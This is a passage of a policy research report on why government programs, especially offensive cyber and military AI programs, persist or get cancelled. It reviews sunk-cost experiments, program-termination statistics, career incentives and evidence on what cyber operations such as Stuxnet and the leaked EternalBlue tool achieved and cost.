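In *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), an article on the political science website Good Authority, Sheffer and Loewen interpret the gap as a stronger pull toward the sunk-cost fallacy. The numbers in the problem allow another interpretation.

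| Shortfall so far | New money | Projected return | Projected gain | Politicians in favor | Citizens in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million | 86% | 72% |
| $200 million | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million | 81% | 70% |

Anyone who believed the department's projection should have voted yes, because the new money would bring back more than it cost. Politicians may have trusted the department more than citizens did. The experiment also had no version without a sunk cost, so it cannot show how many politicians would have approved the same deal for a new program.

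If politicians had a simple sunk-cost bias, their support would have been higher when the government had lost more. It was 5 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the larger shortfall came with both a worse record and a larger promised gain.

If politicians do trust official projections more than other people do, this helps explain how a weak program can keep its funding even when sunk costs don't influence anyone's decision. Its managers only need to promise that the next payment will fix the problem.

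The same researchers found much larger effects in two other tasks. In one, about 155 politicians chose between a certain result and a gamble in a public health crisis. When the researchers described the options as gains, 41 percent of politicians gambled, compared with 80 percent when they described equivalent options as losses. Among citizens, the share rose from 36 percent to 71 percent. This fits prospect theory and suggests that politicians may gamble on a failing program if its supporters can persuade them to see cancellation as a loss.

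In the other task, politicians chose between two economic plans. One had 3 percent growth and a 3 percent deficit, and the other had 5 percent growth and a 5 percent deficit. When the researchers presented the 3 percent plan as current policy, 69 percent of the politicians chose it, but only about 34 percent did when the 5 percent plan was presented that way. A program may therefore gain a large advantage from already existing, whatever it has cost so far.

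### People who stop too early

Past spending can also make people quit. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), Chip Heath argued that people set a mental budget for a project and stop once their total spending would exceed it, even if continuing would pay. For example, suppose someone has set a limit of 100 and spent 95. Spending another 15 would finish the project and bring in 40, a gain of 25, but it would take the total to 110, so the person stops. Heath's experiments supported this, and he concluded that people escalate mainly when they haven't set a budget or can't easily track their spending.

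Outsiders cannot easily track spending on offensive cyber programs. If the people who approve the money have the same difficulty, Heath's theory would predict escalation. If a program has a single, well-known cost limit, officials might instead cancel it just before it became useful.

Most of the evidence for sunk-cost effects comes from hypothetical cases, and people may behave differently when the consequences are real. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral tested the same participants with hypothetical scenarios and with real consequences. According to Białek and colleagues, participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the hypothetical scenarios but the reverse effect in their actual behavior. This is a serious problem for using Staw's results from students or Sheffer's from politicians to predict what officials will do with a real budget.

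Other researchers have found the usual effect in behavior. Ned Augenblick found it in penny auctions, where every bidder pays but only the highest one gets the product. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* calls the earlier behavioral evidence "limited and inconsistent" and presents two new experiments. In the first, people persisted more after investing their own effort, even though stopping would have wasted nothing. In the second, they persisted more after a partner had invested the effort. An official who takes over a program might feel a similar obligation to the people who built it.

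Overall, the sunk-cost effect is probably real in some settings, but it is too unreliable for anyone to assume it in a particular program.

### Rewards for persisting

Even an unbiased official has a reason to persist if other people reward persistence. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, tested whether people do this. In one experiment, 390 American adults read about the head of an airline company who was deciding whether to spend $1 million on a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor had just begun selling a faster and cheaper one. In one version, the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90 percent finished. In the other, it had spent nothing. Participants learned what the executive decided and rated the executive's competence from 1 to 5.

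Another 400 people read about a governor who was deciding whether to spend $4 billion on an infrastructure project after a study found that new technology had sharply reduced demand for it. The state had already spent either $36 billion or nothing on it. Umphres based this case loosely on California's high-speed railway. The table shows the average competence ratings.

| Decision maker | Nothing spent, went ahead | Nothing spent, declined | Much spent, continued | Much spent, stopped |
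|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline executive | 3.63 | 3.98 | 4.08 | 3.46 |
| Governor | 3.08 | 3.96 | 3.62 | 3.11 |

Participants recognized that both projects were poor investments, since they preferred leaders who declined to start them. But once the money had been spent, they preferred leaders who continued. This preference was fairly large (d = 0.80 for the executive and 0.72 for the governor), and participants were also more willing to vote for a governor who continued. Some may have reasoned that a project 90 percent complete was more likely to work than one nobody had started, which would make their preference partly sensible.

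In these two experiments, participants might also have blamed the leaders who stopped for making the first investment. Umphres avoided this problem in a later experiment with 925 people, where the decision maker took over after that investment. Participants had 20 cents to divide between themselves and the decision maker, who was actually fictitious. They gave 26 percent more to a decision maker who persisted than to one who stopped. When Umphres repeated the test with 622 people, the difference was 20 percent. Both differences were little more than a penny, but participants were giving up their own money. Ratings of competence, but not of warmth, accounted for the larger reward. People who had studied sunk costs were no less likely to favor continuing.

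Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022) found in *Staying the course* that persistence also earns trust. In three experiments with 3,888 people in total, observers rated people who escalated as more trustworthy than people who cut their losses, and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. The trust was partly deserved, because those who had escalated returned 15 percent more money. Observers may therefore be treating persistence as a sign of character. That can be sensible when choosing a business partner but still lead to bad decisions about a program.

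Trust and a reputation for competence matter for promotions and later jobs, so a bias in how people judge others can become a career incentive. In the previous section's model, an official with 2 percent of both the benefit and the cost, and no other stake, would lose 0.4 by continuing the invented program. If continuing also brought a reputational reward worth 0.5, the official would gain 0.1 and so would continue, while the country would still lose 20.

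It is less clear that people persist to win this reward. Dorison and colleagues found that people were equally likely to escalate in public and in private, possibly because they had already absorbed how others would judge them. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decision, although the researchers had not predicted this. Sheffer's politicians showed no such effect. Among those who read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote, 81 percent supported the extension, compared with 86 percent of the others. If Dorison and colleagues are right, giving officials more privacy would do little to help them quit.

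The participants in these reward experiments also differed from the people who decide an official's career. Umphres recruited ordinary adults online and had them judge a stranger from a short story. Members of a promotion board or congressional committee know far more and have seen many programs fail, so they might respect an official who ends one. Experiments with such evaluators would provide much better evidence of a career incentive.

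### Group decisions and accountability

Officials usually decide in groups, where colleagues could in principle catch one person's mistake. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments that tested this with biases that can make people favor confrontation. The biases were reactive devaluation, which is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it; the intentionality bias, which is the tendency to assume that someone meant to cause a harmful result; and the willingness to take risks to avoid losses.

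Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as biased as individuals. It made little difference whether a group had a leader or its members were equals, and diverse groups did about as well as groups of similar people. The researchers did not test sunk costs, so this is only indirect evidence about failing programs. But it suggests that discussion alone won't stop a committee from seeing cancellation as a loss.

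The results also bear on rivalry between states. In the arms-race game from the previous section, two governments might both prefer restraint if each trusted the other. A group of officials that discounts every offer from the rival and sees hostile intent behind every accident could miss the chance for mutual restraint as easily as one person would. Their government would then fund a program against a partly imagined threat, though every official might sincerely believe the threat was real.

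Making people explain their decisions has not reliably reduced escalation either. Renshon cites research in which accountability did so only under certain conditions, and only if people knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves. If they learned this after deciding, it could make escalation worse. Even the more hopeful results are uncertain. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a page from a project that tracks replications, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the effects of accountability from a well-known earlier experiment. They followed its materials and procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability.

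### From one decision to a large program

These tasks took minutes, while a military program can last for decades and outlast the careers of the people who began it. A new leader may find it easier to stop the program, but Renshon cites experiments in which people tried hard to justify the decisions of those they had replaced.

Military rivalry also changes what counts as a mistake. In the airline story, the competitor's better plane was the main reason to stop. A defense ministry that learns of a rival's better weapon may see that as a reason to spend more, and it may be right. The opponent in the Island Game was a computer program that pushed players back however well they played. Nobody in these experiments had to consider whether stopping would encourage a rival or calm it.

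Secrecy could make quitting either easier or harder. Umphres's participants knew how much the project had cost and what the warning signs were. Few people know this about a secret cyber program, so an official could end one without losing face in public. But those who do know may be colleagues who helped build it, and their opinion could matter more to the official's career than the public's.

The experiments on spending also had one person decide, while a real program needs decisions from many people. The rule for combining those decisions can matter more than anyone's bias. Suppose five officials review a program independently, and each has an 84 percent chance of wanting to continue, the rate among Sheffer's politicians. If all five must approve, it survives 42 percent of the time. At the citizens' rate of 71 percent, it survives only 18 percent of the time. But if the program continues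 unless all five agree to stop it, it survives more than 99 percent of the time at either rate.

Stopgap funding works more like the second rule, because existing programs continue unless Congress acts. Real officials also don't judge independently, since many rely on the same assessments from the department that runs the program. If those assessments are too optimistic, adding more reviewers will not help much.

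## Statistics on program survival, careers and contracts

A program survives easily when stopping it requires everyone's agreement. Even so, records of agencies and weapons programs show that the US government ends them more often than the popular idea of immortal bureaucracy suggests. These endings tend to follow a change of party control or a falling budget, and there is much less evidence that poor results cause them.

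### How long agencies last

In the best-known early count, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal organizations of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the earlier group had disappeared. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) puts that loss at 15 percent over the 50 years.

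Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's method misses many terminations. An agency that Congress founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950 would appear in neither of his lists. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may last longer than independent ones, and admitted that his selection favored continuity.

Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) had ended, though Lewis reported 62 percent. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis removed agencies meant to be temporary, along with a few errors, and still found that 57 percent had ended.

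Many of these endings were only partial. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions changed while its staff and some of its work continued. In 1995, Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service also lost its independence that year, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. Only the Bureau of Mines case comes close to what this report means by stopping a program, so the 59 percent figure overstates how often the government stops the work itself.

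Politics partly explains when agencies end. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The risk also more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government, another sign that many endings were reorganizations.

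Organizations can also end without a change of the party in power. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organizations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Of those that had ended, 83 percent ended while the Democrats, who had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress. Organizations created for economic relief lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others. Many of the relief organizations probably ended because the emergency had passed.

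In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians wait before closing a disappointing agency because they learn about it mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters, and because closure is hard to undo, so more information is worth waiting for. An agency's risk of being closed should therefore start low, rise as evidence builds up, and fall again as the remaining agencies prove themselves. The data roughly fit this pattern, with the risk peaking about five years after an agency's creation.

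Waiting can be right even when a program looks bad. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has a 30 percent chance of being worth 40 and a 70 percent chance of losing 20. Committing to it now has an expected value of 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 20 = −2, which is worse than stopping. Suppose also that one more year of tests would cost 10 and reveal the answer, and that nobody could restart the program after closing it. Paying for the tests and continuing only if the result is good has an expected value of 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2, so an official with no career at stake should keep the program for another year.

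This is a good argument for patience with a new military AI program, but only if politicians learn something while they wait. When a program is secret, politicians outside a small group see few of its failures, so they could wait a long time without learning much. The model is also only partly tested. Carpenter and Lewis did not check whether agencies were ended soon after visible failures, and could not rule out that agencies become more expensive to run in their first few years.

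### Canceled weapons programs

Counts of weapons programs are closer to the subject, and they define an ending more strictly. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2016* (2016) looked at major programs that had been approved for full engineering development and appeared in reports to Congress from 1997 to 2015. Of the 136 that had either stopped or reached a first usable capability, 22 had stopped without reaching it. McNicol's *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (2017), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, found 58 cancellations among 312 programs that entered engineering development between fiscal 1965 and 2009.

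| Source | What it counted | Period | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Federal organizations that existed in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 15% |
| Lewis | Agencies created from 1946 on | 1946–1997 | 59% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | The same agencies, without temporary ones | 1946–1997 | 57% |
| Boin and colleagues | Organizations created in 1933–1936 | To 2007 | 75% |
| Department of Defense | Major weapons programs | 1997–2015 | 16% |
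| McNicol | Major weapons programs | 1965–2016 | 19% |

The base rate of cancellation for major weapons programs is therefore a little under one in five. That is low compared with the figures for agencies, but a weapons program is supposed to finish. Most of the programs that weren't cancelled delivered something and then closed, so the other four-fifths should not be counted as programs that could not be stopped.

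The 22 programs in the Pentagon's count had spent $58.3 billion on development in fiscal 2017 dollars, according to its table (the text gives $53.5 billion). Two Army programs, the Future Combat Systems and the Comanche helicopter, account for just over half of the $58.3 billion. CSBA's *Why the Pentagon Spent $46B on 12 Weapon Programs it Never Finished* reports similar findings for 2001 to 2011.

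The median program among the 22 had spent 82 percent of its original development budget when it ended, and eight had spent all of it or more. Past spending therefore does not guarantee that a program survives, but it may make survival more likely. Testing this would require comparing programs that had equally good prospects but had spent different amounts.

Pentagon officials often cancel programs themselves. McNicol attributed 21 of the 58 cancellations to the military services, 23 to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 10 to Congress and 4 to the White House. The figure for the Secretary's office is probably too high, because McNicol assigned it every case without evidence pointing elsewhere. The services' figure also needs care, because a service sometimes cancels a program that it expects the Secretary or Congress to cancel otherwise. Cancelling first gives the service more say over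 where the money goes, so organizational interest can end a program as well as preserve one.

Half of the cancellations came within 4.8 years of the start of engineering development, and only one of the 58 programs had reached full production. This is partly because McNicol's definition excludes any program that delivered complete units for regular use. For example, the F-22 does not count as canceled, even though the Pentagon bought only 29 percent of the fighters it had planned.

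Falling budgets are the best predictor of cancellation in these data. McNicol found that 32 of the 58 cancellations came in two periods when procurement funding fell sharply, fiscal 1986–1994 and 2009–2013. Cancellations averaged about 2.3 a year in those periods and 0.7 a year otherwise. In a simple statistical model, a cluster as large as the first would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000, and one as large as the second about 4 times in 100.

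Rivalry between states could explain this pattern, because the first decline included the end of the Cold War, which reduced both the threat and the money. Organizational interest could also explain it, if leaders gave up the programs they cared about least. It would help to know whether the canceled programs were the least useful or only the least popular with their services, but a count of cancellations doesn't show this.

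Poor cost performance is a much weaker predictor. *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015) has cost estimates for 176 programs.

| Growth in cost per unit | Programs | Canceled | Share canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 percent | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Less than 50 percent | 126 | 15 | 12% |

Eighty percent of the programs with very high cost growth survived, even though a law requires a review of large overruns. The real link between cost growth and cancellation may be somewhat stronger, because the researchers had estimates for fewer than half of the canceled programs and the last cost report before a cancellation often misses the worst of the growth. Some of these expensive weapons may also have been worth finishing despite their cost.

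The government eventually canceled 42 percent of the programs that entered engineering development in fiscal 1987–1989, an unusually high share. McNicol and colleagues think one reason was that the second Reagan administration put less emphasis on a policy against starting more programs than later budgets could support. The episode may matter for forecasts of military AI programs, because those in the fiscal 2027 request could run into the same problem if Congress does not sustain the increase in funding.

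These base rates apply only loosely to offensive cyber programs. McNicol and colleagues left out special access programs, which have extra secrecy restrictions, and none of the counts includes small programs. Cyber Command can abandon a tool, or DAWG a type of drone, without the cancellation being counted. The termination rate for such work could be much higher or lower than one in five.

### Program managers and later jobs

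Some incentives to keep spending apply to whole organizations. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a system that rewards the Pentagon for awarding large contracts early and committing funds quickly, so that the money is not "lost" to another program. Officials often measure success by money spent instead of capability delivered. One of GAO's examples is a GPS control system that the Space Force ended in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO chose its examples to illustrate waste, so they don't show how common such cases are.

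A manager's personal incentives depend partly on how long the job lasts. Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Delays account for some of this. In 2024, GAO found that programs that had already delivered had taken 11 years on average, 3 more than planned.

Program managers leave long before their programs end. In a 2008 assessment, GAO found that 39 major programs begun since 2001 had been in development for about 37 months on average. Their managers had stayed for about 17 months, less than half of what Pentagon policy required. Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023) quotes Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, telling a Senate hearing that some military managers had left well before the four years then expected.

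Even a manager who stays for four years sees only a third of a 12-year program. If each manager stayed 17 months, the program would have eight or nine of them. In the model of one official's calculation, short tenures lower b, the official's share of the costs, so a manager might well prefer to keep a troubled program going and let a successor deal with it.

But rapid turnover could also make a program easier to stop, if new managers have fewer past decisions to defend. Tenure figures don't show which effect is larger. To find out, a study would need to compare similar programs with long-serving and short-serving managers, and account for managers who may have left because their program was already in trouble.

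Short careers also affect what officers do next. Acquisition Talk estimates that an officer who starts acquisition work in the eighth year of service, and spends half of each 2,000-hour year on it, reaches 10,000 hours of practice and becomes proficient in about year 18. The officer can retire in year 20. The 10,000-hour rule is only a rule of thumb, but contractors may have an innocent reason to hire retired officers, who have just become good at a job that few other people know.

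Defense contractors hire many former Pentagon officials. GAO found in 2008 that 52 contractors had employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had once overseen. GAO did not present these as violations of the law. William Hartung and Dillon Fisher of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military spending, found that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between mid-2018 and mid-2023 went on to work in or for the arms industry, broadly defined to include consulting, lobbying and advising investors.

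These counts show that officials, particularly the most senior, have a real opportunity to move into contractor jobs, but not that anyone kept a weak program alive to get one. The Quincy figure covers a very small and senior group, while GAO's covers many more people but includes nothing about how they made decisions in office. A better study would compare officials who later joined a contractor with colleagues in similar posts who did not, and check whether the first group had been more favorable to that contractor's programs. Even if they had been, the contractor might have hired people who already believed in its products.

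### Committee seats and contracts

Members of Congress have an obvious reason to protect programs that employ their voters, but the evidence that they steer contracts to their own districts is mixed. Carol Goss found in 1972 that districts represented on the House Armed Services Committee had more jobs on military bases, but not more jobs in defense industry. Kenneth Mayer, in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), found little sign that politics decided which companies won contracts. But Thomas Carsey and Barry Rundquist (1999) found in Cold War data on the states that seats on the House defense committee brought more procurement money, mainly to states represented by the majority party.

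Cause and effect are hard to separate here because legislators from places with large bases or factories try to get onto these committees. A member's district may have had its contracts long before the member joined the committee. A study of where the money goes would also miss efforts to save failing programs. A company may win a contract on its merits, and its representatives may then defend the program after those merits have disappeared.

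Two of the survival datasets offer indirect evidence on whether legislators protect programs. Lewis thinks agencies created by law last longer partly because they can build support among legislators on the committees that oversee and fund them. McNicol found that Congress initiated only 17 percent of weapons cancellations. That could mean legislators protect programs, but the Pentagon also knows more about its programs and acts earlier in the yearly cycle, so it would probably cancel more of them than Congress even if legislators didn't protect them.

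### Officers and civilians on strategy

If military organizations prefer offense, as Posen and Van Evera argue, officers should favor it more than civilians do. *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy* (Kimminau, 2001), a doctoral dissertation by Jon Kimminau, then an Air Force lieutenant colonel, tested this by comparing what US officers and civilians wrote and said about strategy from 1995 to 2000. It used dictionaries of key terms to score how much each text favored offense, and also scored how much uncertainty the texts expressed and how much they drew on history.

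Overall, officers took more offensive positions than civilians. The difference was statistically significant, but it was large only in doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight. On national missile defense, civilians were more offensive. Officers were more offensive in discussions of how to carry out an operation, and civilians in discussions of whether to act at all.

This limits the theory considerably. A decision to fund or use an offensive cyber program is closer to a question of whether to act. If Kimminau's pattern holds for such decisions, civilian officials could push for offense as easily as officers could. Persistent engagement, however, is a matter of doctrine, where the theory works best.

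Treating "the military" as one group also hides differences. The Air Force and Navy resembled each other, as did the Army and Marine Corps. Civilians who worked in defense fell between the officers and other civilians. Kimminau concluded that differences in resources and social structure could explain the results about as well as military culture could.

These data give less support to Posen's claim that officers try to reduce uncertainty. In doctrine, officers expressed more uncertainty than civilians did. Kimminau suggests that groups may include more uncertainty when they feel competent in a subject or responsible for it, which would make expressing uncertainty a sign of expertise. But an officer can acknowledge uncertainty in writing and still prefer plans that reduce it.

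The study measured language, which is only indirect evidence about budget decisions. The military also produces most doctrine, so the civilians who write about it may be an unusual group. The texts predate Cyber Command and describe a period when the United States had no equal rival. Repeating the study with recent writing on cyber operations and military AI would be valuable.

### How cyber forces spread

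Testing the theory that states copy one another for legitimacy requires evidence from many countries. *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020) presents the first comprehensive dataset of military cyber organizations, covering 2000 to 2018. The dataset includes only active-duty organizations with both the capability and the authority to direct operations on computer networks for strategic ends. Those operations can be defense, spying or attack, so a country in the dataset does not necessarily have an offensive program.

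Militaries had been developing cyber capabilities since the late 1980s, but formal cyber commands came much later and then spread quickly. The United States and South Korea created theirs in 2010, Colombia in 2011, and Britain, Turkey and Spain in 2013.

A wave like this is consistent with both imitation and rivalry, but the variety of the organizations is some evidence against simple copying. Blessing sorted them by whether they belonged to a branch, a service or a joint organization, and by three levels of command, from a subordinate unit to a unified command, which gives nine possible structures. If governments mainly wanted to look like respected peers, one might expect most of them to choose the same structure, though a government could also copy a command's name and ignore its structure.

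Blessing attributes the differences to the size of the military, which makes some kinds of change easier and others harder. The dissertation follows each force from before its adoption through introduction, modification, expansion and full implementation, and estimates how likely it is to move from one stage to another. The two main case studies are the United States, where a large military built its cyber force in many small steps, and Estonia, which has a small military.

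A large military that keeps reorganizing its cyber force may be adapting to experience or only avoiding hard questions about results. A dataset of organizational forms would look the same in both cases, which makes persistence harder to judge.

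## Data on what offensive cyber operations achieve and cost

Public data support critics' claim that cyber operations rarely make a rival government offer concessions. There is much less evidence about the other benefits supporters claim, such as intelligence and help to conventional forces, or about the strategic harm the operations may cause.

### Concessions and retaliation

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues maintain the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which covers cyber operations between pairs of rival states. A paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses it to analyze 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. One operation may consist of thousands of separate intrusions with a common purpose. The researchers sorted the operations by tactic:

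- Disruption is cheap harassment, such as defacing a website or flooding it with traffic.
- Espionage is the theft of information.
- Degradation damages or destroys part of the target's networks or the things they control.

They also recorded whether the target made a political concession, and how severe its strongest cyber response was within a year.

Only 11 operations (4 percent) led to even a temporary concession, and in all 11 the attacker also used other pressure, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. Most of the 11 were long US counterespionage operations, usually against China or Russia. The target responded with a cyber operation in 89 cases (33 percent). Of these responses, 54 were minor, and 25 of the other 35 were by the US to repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Rivals rarely responded with anything more severe than the original operation.

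A later version of the dataset runs to 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that it contains 433 incidents, 2.8 percent of which led to a concession, down from 4.5 percent in the earlier version. (The article gives the earlier total as 266 incidents, not 272.) Both percentages work out to about 12 concessions, so the 167 additional incidents seem to have added none.

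These rates include spying, which is not an offensive operation and seldom aims at a concession. Spying makes up 61 percent of the later dataset, leaving about 168 cases of disruption and degradation. Even if all 12 concessions came from those cases, the success rate would be only 7 percent.

A low success rate for cyber coercion is hard to interpret without a comparison, because sanctions and threats often fail too. *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (Valeriano, 2017) cites then-unpublished research in which serious cyber operations meant to change a rival's behavior did much worse than other methods of coercion.

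The retaliation data help supporters more, because they weaken the objection that cyber attacks lead to dangerous escalation. The Cato paper still warns that persistent engagement makes escalation more likely, because a rival that finds US hackers in its networks can't easily tell whether they are there to spy, defend or prepare an attack. The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction, since the paper's data end before the United States adopted the doctrine in 2018.

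The low rate of retaliation might not hold in a crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that in fairly peaceful times, such as the decades since the Cold War, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal way to respond, but that in an acute crisis they create more chances for provocation and mistakes. If so, data from calm years would be of little use to a government estimating the risk in a crisis.

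### What public data miss

The researchers work from news and technical reports, so they can include only publicly reported operations. They used the same kinds of public sources for US operations as for those of other countries. US government agencies also contributed to the later version, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces bias they cannot remove.

Missing cases could bias the success rate in either direction. The data omit sabotage that the victim mistakes for a faulty machine, as well as failed break-ins that nobody notices. If there were one secret operation for each of the 433 known incidents, and 20 percent of the secret ones won a concession, the overall rate would be about 11 percent. But that would require 87 more concessions between rival states, which would be hard to hide even if their cause stayed secret.

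Incident counts also depend heavily on definitions. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from EuRepoC, a European project, lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. The database described in Entrikin and Lucyshyn's *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* held 16,382 events by February 2026. According to EuRepoC's *Quantifying Cyber Conflict*, published estimates range from thousands of incidents a year to billions. Larger counts are useful for studying cyber threats in general, but they don't add information about what states gain from attacks.

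Valeriano suggests using wargames to estimate how often operations succeed. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, is skeptical. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she recounts asking an organizer of a National Security Agency (NSA) exercise how many attempts a successful break-in takes. The organizers did not collect that data because recording each attempt would have distracted participants. They also considered the exercise too artificial to be a good source.

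Concessions are also the wrong measure for many operations. An operation that disables an enemy's radar for an hour may be very useful in a war, but these statistics would count it as a failure. Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, notes that armies, navies and air forces seldom decide a conflict alone, so it is unfair to expect this of cyber operations. Although the low concession rate is good evidence against using cyber operations for coercion, it is weak evidence against having them at all.

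### The Stuxnet estimate

A detailed study of one operation can include costs and benefits that a large dataset leaves out. The best-known example is Slayton's study of Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel built to sabotage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The worm became public in 2010.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the balance depends on what each side stands to gain or lose as well as on costs, which many officials believe are lower for the attacker. For each side, she subtracts the cost of the operation or the defense from the value of success, then compares the two results. The comparison applies only to a particular operation between particular opponents.

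Slayton estimates that Stuxnet cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions. She explains in a policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), that most of the cost on both sides was skilled labor. The attackers needed hackers to find unknown flaws and nuclear engineers who knew how to disrupt enrichment. They also needed details that computers don't usually hold, such as how the plant's staff controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Getting these details required human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks.

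Slayton estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. She estimates that both sides valued the program at about $10 billion a year, based partly on the revenue they were willing to lose over it. She concludes that Stuxnet was relatively ineffective and probably cost the attackers more than the defender.

But Slayton's figures don't show that Stuxnet was a bad investment for the attackers. If a year without the program was worth $10 billion to them, a three-month delay was worth up to $2.5 billion. If the operation cost $300 million, an 11-day delay would have paid for it. Whether Iran spent less than the attackers matters in a long spending competition, but it doesn't change the attackers' net benefit.

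This calculation probably overstates the benefit, because Iran could make up for lost time. According to another Cato Institute paper, Stuxnet damaged about 980 centrifuges, a fifth of those at Natanz. During the attacks, Iran increased the number of centrifuges in operation and raised its output of low-enriched uranium from 80 to 120 kilograms a month. Slayton also thinks the worm probably strengthened Iran's resolve and encouraged it to develop its own cyber operations, which would be a strategic drawback of the attack.

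An earlier estimate gives the opposite result on costs. In *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Malone (2012) concluded that the defender spent about $7 for every $1 the attackers spent. The table compares the two estimates.

| | Slayton | Malone |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' cost | Hundreds of millions of dollars | $4.7 million |
| Defender's cost | Tens of millions of dollars | $34.3 million |
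| Who spent more | Attackers | Defender |

Malone and Slayton roughly agree on the defender's cost, so nearly all of their disagreement is about the attackers' costs. Malone's estimate for the attackers covers ten people working for four years at ordinary US government salaries, their computing equipment and one $20,000 centrifuge, plus 25 percent for secrecy. It leaves out the human spies, whom Slayton considers a major expense. To calculate Iran's cost, Malone estimated its whole nuclear budget and assumed that it spent the same share on security as the US nuclear weapons agency did, though Iran would have paid for much of that security even without Stuxnet.

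Slayton's estimate of the attackers' cost is therefore more convincing, but also rough. She says her figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude and that she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are.

Valeriano objects that Stuxnet was probably an outlier, since Natanz had no connection to outside networks, which made it cheap to defend. Slayton replies that the case is worth studying because other states want to do the same thing, and hackers have since caused blackouts in Ukraine. Ralph Langner, an expert on industrial control systems, estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack (quoted in Schneier 2013, *More on Stuxnet*). Other states could save most of that money if they don't mind getting caught.

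### The cost of a leaked tool

Iran's response harmed the attackers only indirectly. A leaked tool can do more direct damage, as happened with EternalBlue, which the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to a 2017 Washington Post investigation, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, and former employees said it produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence.

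The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone might have stolen its hacking tool EternalBlue, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US government blamed North Korea for the attack. In June, malware called NotPetya used EternalBlue and other methods to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

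Estimates of WannaCry's damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The usual figure for NotPetya is $10 billion, a White House estimate that Wired reported in 2018. The article also listed losses at six large companies, including the drugmaker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, totaling about $2.3 billion. The rest of the $10 billion covers companies whose losses are less well documented, so the true total could be much lower or higher.

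It is even harder to decide how much of this damage to blame on the NSA. Both attacks came after Microsoft had issued a fix, so victims could have prevented some of the harm. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that had the fix. North Korea and Russia might well have attacked with other tools if EternalBlue had not existed. But if the leak caused even a tenth of the damage in the highest estimates, that would be $1.4 billion, more than the $903 million that Cyber Command requested in fiscal 2026 for its tools and infrastructure.

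Some of that harm fell on other countries, so it counts against the net benefit to the United States only if it damaged American alliances or trade. But the estimates leave out what other criminals and spies did with the tool. They also leave out the benefit of the intelligence the NSA collected, which nobody outside the government can estimate.

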